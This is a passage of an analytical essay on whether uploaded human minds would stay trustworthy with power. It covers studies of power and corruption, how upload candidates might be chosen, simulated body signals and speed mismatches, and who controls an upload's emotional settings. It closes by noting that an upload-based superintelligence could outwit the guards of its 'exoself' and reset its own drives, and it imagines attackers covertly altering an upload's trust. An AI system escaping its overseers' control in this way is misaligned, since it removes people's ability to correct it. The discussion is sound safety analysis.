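In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues had 118 students tell one another about painful experiences. Listeners who generally felt more powerful responded with less compassion. But the researchers measured how powerful people felt without trying to change it, so the link may exist because colder people tend to feel more powerful.

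Other researchers have tried to make people feel powerful. For *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a letter E on their own forehead. A third of those who wrote about having power drew it so that it looked right to them and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 percent of the others, a difference of a handful of students. *Many Labs 3* (2016), by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, repeated an experiment from the same paper with more than 3,000 people and found no effect of power.

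The evidence that richer people behave worse is also weak. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012), in *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior*, watched 274 cars at a junction and 152 at a pedestrian crossing in California. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others. Minah Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both studies and did not find the pattern. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) analysed large surveys and mostly found that richer people gave and volunteered more. James Andreoni and colleagues (2021) deliberately misdelivered envelopes in a Dutch city, and rich households returned more of them than poor households did. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how badly the poor households needed the money.

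Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from having it, so the failed replications are weak evidence about how a real ruler would behave. An experiment with real stakes gives more reason to worry. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that shrank the group's total. Among 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options did this more often. In a second study of 240 people, those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but this difference disappeared in later rounds.

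### Officials who could not be punished

Diplomats in New York did not have to pay parking fines until late 2002. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over about five years. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had almost none, while those from countries with widespread corruption had many. When the city gained the right to remove the diplomats' special number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent.

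Many diplomats evidently parked legally only when they feared a penalty. The Scandinavians parked legally without that fear, so something they had brought from home must have been enough. But they gave up little by doing so, and a parking space is a small temptation compared with what a superintelligence could take.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found a similar effect where more was at stake. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* uses audits of Brazilian towns, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less public money than those who could not.

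King Leopold II shows how much one man's conduct can depend on who can stop him. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where nobody he ruled could remove him, and his agents took hostages and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. Historians think millions may have died. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to the different limits on his power. Racism surely contributed too, as it did in Hume's example of Europeans in the Americas, but it could do more harm where its victims could not resist.

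### Changed, revealed or selected

When a powerful person behaves badly, power may have changed her or revealed what she was already like. People who behave badly may also be better at getting power, or want it more.

Power mainly revealed what Leopold was already like. The same man ruled both countries in the same years, so neither a slow change in his character nor the way he came to power can explain why he ruled them so differently. The diplomats also fit this explanation, because their behaviour changed as soon as the rules did. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, fits it too. In their experiment, 102 students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Among those the researchers had prompted to feel powerful, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points, and those who cared a great deal took about 5.5.

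The best evidence that power changes people comes from Bendahan's second study, in which honest leaders behaved worse as they played more rounds. But power may not have changed all of them, since some may have needed a few rounds to notice what they could get away with.

Selection can produce the same appearance without anyone changing. Suppose 10 percent of people would abuse power, and they are four times as likely as others to seek it. Then the share of abusers among those who seek power is

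(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31 percent

Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) found something like this. Their advertisement for a study "of prison life" attracted volunteers who were more aggressive and less empathetic than those who answered an otherwise identical advertisement that didn't mention prison. The direction of the effect can vary, though. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) tested more than 600 students in India and found that those who cheated at dice were keener on government jobs. In Denmark, where officials are rarely corrupt, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that honest students were keener on such jobs.

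The precautions an upload's makers should take depend on which of the three explanations is right. If power reveals what people are already like, the makers need to know how she behaves when nobody can stop her. If power changes people, someone has to keep checking her behavior even if her record is good. If the main problem is which people end up with power, the makers should worry about who volunteers to be uploaded.

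### Copies as company

An upload who felt lonely could copy herself, but it is hard to say whether that would help. After Tomova's experiment, NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses* (2020) described how much and what kind of contact satisfies the need as a vital next question. At first, the copy would have no news or stories that the upload didn't already know. Within a few months they would have different news, and perhaps they could then be friends.

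As critics of each other they would be much less useful. Suppose an upload asks three people whether a plan is fair, and each judges such questions correctly 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If an upload asks five people who are each right 70 percent of the time and who make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. But if she asks copies of herself who all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 percent of the time however many she asks. Worse, she may feel more confident because a hundred copies agreed.

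New copies would have little need of one another either, since each could do whatever the others can. People learn to bargain with strangers partly because strangers have something they lack. New copies would not have this reason to bargain, though they would have to compete for computing time and could quarrel over it. Copies who worked in different trades for some years would need each other more.

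Companions that an upload chose or designed to be agreeable could be worse than copies of herself, because a copy of a blunt woman would still be blunt. If the signs of company are enough to satisfy her, as the taste of water was for Keramati and Gutkin's thirsty animals, a cheerful simulated friend who never objected to anything might end her loneliness completely. Her craving would have led her to company that gave her none of the correction real friends provide. Kings surrounded by flatterers have had the same problem, but flatterers have wants of their own and may eventually complain.

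### Choosing whom to upload

If power mainly reveals character, it makes sense to upload someone good. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed a way to find such a person, drawing on how NASA chose its first astronauts.

Applicants would be volunteers aged between 21 and 65. The organisers would exclude the research team and their relatives, as well as people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. The rest would take tests of personality, intelligence and values, which the organisers would make long and tedious to put off anyone not serious. Finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed. Feygin and colleagues hoped to upload several people from different cultures so they would have company, and preferably a team of AI safety researchers who could guard against one of them going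 wrong.

They used Schwartz's ten values to describe the ideal candidate. She would value universalism and benevolence, as well as achievement, self-direction and stimulation, which are associated with a sense of wellbeing. She would care less about power and tradition. These values fit together awkwardly, because in Schwartz's theory achievement is next to power and tends to conflict with benevolence and universalism. They also wanted someone passive and averse to conflict, who would be pleasant to live with but might not stand up to another upload or to her own copies.

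Candidates are unlikely to answer honestly, because Feygin and colleagues offer the winner "a form of immortality", and anyone who wants that badly enough can work out which answers would help them win. Living with the candidates would expose some of those who were pretending. But throughout those months the candidates would be watched, have no power over anyone and want the researchers to like them, so the researchers couldn't distinguish people who are always decent from people who are decent only under those conditions.

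The earlier calculation shows how much a test can do. Suppose 31 percent of volunteers would abuse power, and the test rejects 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. About 10 percent of those who pass would still be abusers, the same share as in the general population, so the testing would only cancel out the effect of asking for volunteers. If the makers uploaded five people who passed, the chance of including at least one abuser would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The other four might be able to restrain a single abuser if they were independent and about as powerful.

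Feygin and colleagues recognise that an upload would go on changing with experience, and say that, in addition to selection, somebody must be able to hold it accountable. Bendahan's findings on honest leaders suggest that accountability matters more as time passes, since a test taken before the upload can only measure the person at that time, not how the upload later changes.

The organisers could improve the selection by looking for people who have already held power over others with little supervision. A head nurse on a night ward, a prison officer or the guardian of a disabled relative has had years of chances to be cruel or careless without anyone finding out. The organisers could ask the patients, prisoners and relatives how the candidate treated them, once they no longer have anything to fear from the candidate.

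## What a simulated body would have to supply, and who would control it

An upload's makers would have to give her a simulated body, however carefully they chose her. Her brain model would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. In a living person, these regions constantly receive signals from the body. The makers would need to simulate only the signals that healthy organs would have caused, not the working organs themselves.

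Nobody knows how closely each signal would have to match the original. Experiments on patients and animals give some clues, though they mostly measured moods and drives rather than values.

| Signal | What the makers would have to reproduce | How close the match probably has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The resting rate, and how it rises with fear or effort | Fairly close, since a racing heart made mice timid in risky places |
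| Breathing | The rhythm and its timing | Close, since mice stopped freezing sooner when the rhythm no longer reached the brain |
| Gut | Hunger, fullness and nausea | Perhaps rough, since the taste of water rewarded thirsty animals even before their bodies had absorbed any |
| Temperature | A steady, comfortable level | Rough, if the level is normal |
| Hormones | The amount, the daily rhythm and the rate of decay | Varies: a brief rise in testosterone changed little, but a total lack of leptin could make her ravenous |
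| Immune signals | The low background level of a healthy person | Rough, though too high a level could make her lethargic |
| Touch | Pressure, warmth, pain and the feel of being held | Rough for picking up a cup, unknown for affection |

A constant would probably do for some of these. The makers could hold her temperature at 37 degrees, and she might never miss the changes. Her heartbeat is harder to simulate because it has to respond to what she is thinking. If her pulse stays at 65 when she hears that her sister is in hospital, her brain gets the signals of a calm body along with the bad news. One of Hohmann's patients described getting angry as "thinking mad, not shaking mad", and her worry might be similar.

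### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for uploading, assumes that an upload would require simulating the brain and only some parts of the body. The simulated chemistry would cover nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule, and noted that their levels mostly change over seconds or longer. They therefore concluded that a model of body chemistry would be complicated, but relatively simple compared with a model of the brain.

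The arithmetic supports them. Updating 2,500 concentrations once a second takes 2,500 updates a second. One of the brain models they describe has about 10¹⁵ compartments (short stretches of neuron), and a computer might have to update each one 10,000 times a second, for a total of about 10¹⁹ updates a second.

But the makers also have to learn what each chemical does to the brain and how much of it this particular woman had, which is harder than running the model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it only "somewhat likely" that an upload would need a chemical environment like the body's, and rated the difficulty of providing one as medium because of the data required. They added that the problem would grow if proteins mattered too, since one estimate put the number of interactions between human proteins at about 650,000.

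An uploaded woman's usual hormone levels could be hard to determine. The main proposed scanning methods destroy the brain, so technicians would use them just after death or on a frozen brain. If she had just died of pneumonia, for example, her blood would be a poor guide to her usual levels. The people building the upload would have to rely on old blood tests, if she had any, or give her an average woman's hormone levels.

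Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished an adequate body, which gives an upload enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost exactly like the original. They thought an adequate body would be enough for early uploads. That standard is sensible for their aim of finding out whether an upload can walk and talk, but too low to show whether she will still love her husband in ten years.

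### What had changed by 2025

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field seventeen years later and left open whether an emulation needs a realistic body. The argument for one is that hormones and other chemicals constantly alter the brain's state, so keeping someone's temperament and drives might require her own internal chemistry. Her skills also depend on the length of her limbs and the strength of her muscles. The argument against is that lasting memories and traits are in the brain, while the body mostly causes passing states, and people lose limbs or have organs replaced without becoming someone else. *Embodied Brain*, an essay on brain preservation, also distinguishes traits from states, and argues that the brain is the only part of the body known to be impossible to replace without massively affecting memory and core personality.

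Organ replacement is good evidence that nobody needs one particular heart, but weak evidence about having no heart at all, because a transplant patient's new heart still pumps hormones around his body and beats in his chest. The distinction between traits and states holds for a bad mood that lasts an afternoon, but an upload with the wrong chemistry would be in that state every day, and her brain would keep learning during it, which could change her traits.

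Zanichelli and colleagues think experiments will have to settle the matter. They also describe a more basic gap, which is that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. No simulation of the worm *C. elegans* includes its neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that affect a wide range of its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom had already called such effects probably crucial and a sizeable challenge to model. Until they can be modelled, even a perfect body model would be of limited use. It could supply the right amount of leptin, but the leptin would do nothing if the brain model had no working receptors for it.

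### A fruit fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain driving a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the launch, and Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeated the claim that the brain's own circuits drove several distinct behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system worked and makes more modest claims about it.

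The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs into a total that gradually leaks away, and fires when that total crosses a threshold. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, calculates its response and moves the body accordingly.

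In the demonstration the fly followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean itself when virtual dust collected on it, and then ate. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a few of them. Two types steered the fly and another set its forward speed. Separate programs, which came with the existing body model and were changed only slightly, turned these signals into leg movements that imitate how real flies walk. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The fly's simulated visual system had little influence on its behaviour.

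Eon's account describes recognisable behaviour but gives no score for how closely it matches a real fly's. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the accuracy at 91 percent, a figure that does not appear in Eon's account. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each signal from the brain should move the body, and says the results don't prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

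For the question of values, what the model leaves out matters more than how the virtual fly behaves. Eon Systems says the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. A real fly responds differently to sugar depending on whether it is hungry, full or ready to mate. The virtual fly would presumably respond to its hundredth meal the same way as to its first, because it has no drive, in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, for food to reduce.

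A larger map followed in September 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies, a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections. Only about 40 percent of those connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Unlike Eon's model, the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

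The team also compared the male with a female and found 8,069 types of neuron that were the same in both sexes, 138 that differed, 289 that only the male had and 71 that only the female had. A copy of the wiring would keep these differences. But whether a male courts a female at a given moment also depends on his internal state, which the wiring diagram does not record.

A wiring map can't simulate a brain until somebody adds rules for how the neurons behave. Within weeks, hobbyists had added such rules and put versions of the fly into games. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) explains that the Minecraft version uses the same simple kind of neuron as Eon's and leaves out neuromodulators, metabolism and plasticity (the changes in connections that allow learning). The compressed wiring file is about 23 megabytes, so anyone can copy it in seconds.

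These simulated flies walked, groomed and fed before anyone had added hunger, tiredness or memory to the simulation. If human uploads are developed in the same order, an early upload might do useful work and answer questions sensibly but still lack the parts that keep people caring about one another.

### Testing whether the copy is good enough

Engineers therefore need tests that measure more than what an upload can do. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely an upload's behaviour matches the original person's. It proposes one set of tests for the activity of the simulated neurons and another for the person, including tests of memory, planning, language, concern for others and the recall of private events. The aim is to match the original's scores, not to exceed them, so the upload of a dyslexic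 man should also be dyslexic.

Linssen and Koene expect an upload's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift just from leaving her biological body. That would make it hard to tell a faulty copy from a faithful one reacting to the change, so they suggest testing her right after the upload, before the experience has had time to change her.

Testing an uploaded person early is a good way to find copying errors, but it wouldn't reliably show whether her values need bodily signals, because values that do would probably fade only later. A later test could detect the loss, but it couldn't show whether the missing signals or her strange new life had caused it.

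The makers could get around this by starting several uploads from the same scan, giving half of them a full body model and the other half the same model without gut signals. All of them would know they were uploads and would live in similar circumstances, so a consistent difference between the groups would probably come from the gut signals. Linssen and Koene suggest similar comparisons for technical choices such as the length of the simulation's time step.

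The makers would need several copies in each group because even copies that started out identical would become different over time. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed ignoring any error smaller than the brain's natural variability. Suppose two copies with full body models typically differ by 3 points on a values questionnaire after a year. The makers would learn very little if one copy without gut signals differed from them by 4 points, but it would be alarming if a whole group of such copies differed by 12.

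Such an experiment would be hard to justify, since each copy might be a person and half of them would get a body that their makers suspected was harmful. Existing tests are also far more limited. One of the most advanced, ZAPBench, gives a program ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scores how well it predicts the next thirty seconds, which is about a millionth of a year.

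### Keeping the body and brain in time

A body model can supply exactly the right chemicals and still go wrong if it runs at the wrong speed. Uploads could run much faster than biological people, as Hanson's typical em does, and the body would have to keep up. How long a bodily process seems to last depends on the ratio of the two speeds:

felt duration = normal duration × (brain speed / body speed)

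Suppose a woman's simulated brain runs 1,000 times faster than a biological one, while her simulated body runs at normal speed. A stress hormone that takes an hour to clear from her blood would then seem to her to take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

| Event | Normal duration | Brain at 1,000×, body at normal speed | Brain and body both at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between heartbeats | 0.9 seconds | 15 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
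| One breath | 4 seconds | 67 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Clearing a stress hormone | 1 hour | 42 days | 1 hour |
| Daily rhythm of hormones | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 24 hours |
| A chat with a biological friend | 10 minutes | 7 days | 7 days |
| That friend's night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months | 11 months |

With a slow body, one alarming message could leave her tense for six weeks. She might also learn to fear the wrong things. If a surge of adrenaline normally takes ten seconds to reach full strength, she would feel it nearly three hours after the fright. If, as Byrnes thinks, the brain attributes a bad feeling to whatever came just before it, she could come to dread whoever she was talking to by then, without knowing why.

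Speeding up the body model solves this, and it should take little extra computing because the body's share is so small. But it doesn't help with the last two rows of the table, because her friends are not part of the model. She could slow down to normal speed when they visited. For each hour with her mother, though, she would give up 1,000 hours that she could have spent on something else, and anyone paying for her time would notice the loss.

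Running faster would also require her computers to be closer together. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that the computers running a brain at normal speed could be up to 300 kilometres apart before signals between them took longer than signals in a real brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, the limit falls to 300 metres. She could store backups all over the world, but whoever controlled the building that housed those computers would control the copy of her that was running.

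### Who holds the settings

An upload's hunger, fear, attachment and fatigue would depend partly on numbers in a computer. Anyone with access to those numbers could change them to make her hungrier, less afraid or fonder of whoever made the change. Sandberg and Bostrom call the software that runs an upload her "exoself", a term from the novelist Greg Egan. It would allocate computing power, make backups and keep intruders out. They also mention simulated drugs, which would act directly on the brain model.

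Linssen and Koene expect competing companies to run uploads and sell different levels of quality, speed and backup. Someone who could afford only the cheapest level might have a less accurate brain model and be more prone to mental illness. She might also find it hard to leave the company if her model worked only on its hardware. The company could read her memories from her neural activity more easily than anyone can read a living person's.

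They also imagine a virus that tortures an upload through her simulated body until somebody pays a ransom. That attack would be obvious, but an attacker who made her slightly more trusting whenever she dealt with him might never be caught, because she would feel she had simply come to like him.

Much depends on who may change the settings in normal times.

| Who decides | Pressure to remove costly feelings | Main danger |
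|---|---|---|
| The law fixes them at human levels | Indirect, from competitors who ignore the law | Uploads move, or their owners move them, to wherever the law is weakest |
| The upload adjusts them herself | Her own discomfort, and the need to find work | Many small changes that she would have refused as one large one |
| Her employer sets them | Direct, since the employer gets more work | She loses feelings that matter to her but not to the employer |

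Fixed settings protect an upload's feelings best but would cost the most. Suppose running an upload costs $240 a day. Each hour of her work costs $30 if she tires normally and works 8 hours a day, but $10 if she never needs rest and works all 24. Employers in a country that required normal fatigue would therefore pay three times as much per hour of work as their rivals abroad. The rule would also need exceptions, because living people vary. It would be cruel to make a woman who had lived with chronic pain keep it as an upload merely because such pain is human. A permitted range would work better than a single level, but inspectors could enforce it only by looking inside people's minds.

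Letting the upload decide respects her wishes and makes it possible to relieve that pain at once. Her wishes may not be entirely free, though, if employers hire only people who have turned down their fatigue. She could protect herself from hasty changes by agreeing to a waiting period, or by letting a friend veto them. Running fast would weaken these safeguards. If she runs at 1,000 times normal speed, a waiting period of 30 days by her own clock gives a biological friend only 43 minutes to object. Setting the period by the friend's clock would give the friend the full 30 days, but the upload would experience about 82 years of waiting, even for a change that relieved a headache. She could avoid this by slowing down while she waited, but she would then fall behind everyone who didn't.

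An employer who controlled the settings might do the most damage without intending any. A manager might start ten copies of an uploaded accountant with slightly different settings, keep the one that finishes the most work, and repeat this every week. A copy that spends two hours a day talking to her family works eight hours, while one that no longer wants to call them works ten, so the manager keeps the second. The manager never decided to weaken her love for her family and may not know that any of the settings affects it. After a year, the accountant could be polite, skilled and indifferent to everyone she used to love, while her work record showed only improvement.

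The employer would have reason to keep some of the uploaded worker's feelings. Without fear she may be reckless, and if she doesn't care about her colleagues she may cheat them. The employer would also want her to care about the firm and its customers, but wouldn't have the same reason to keep her love for her sister.

People who hoped to make a safe superintelligence from an upload would be in much the same position as this employer. They would want her to work fast, without rest, on problems they had chosen, and they would judge her mainly by results. They would also control settings that could make her loyal to them, so her good character would protect the rest of the world only as long as they didn't change it. A law that fixed the settings and took them out of these people's control would help while she was weak enough for others to enforce it. Once she could outwit the people guarding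 her exoself, she could set her own hunger, fear and attachment however she liked.
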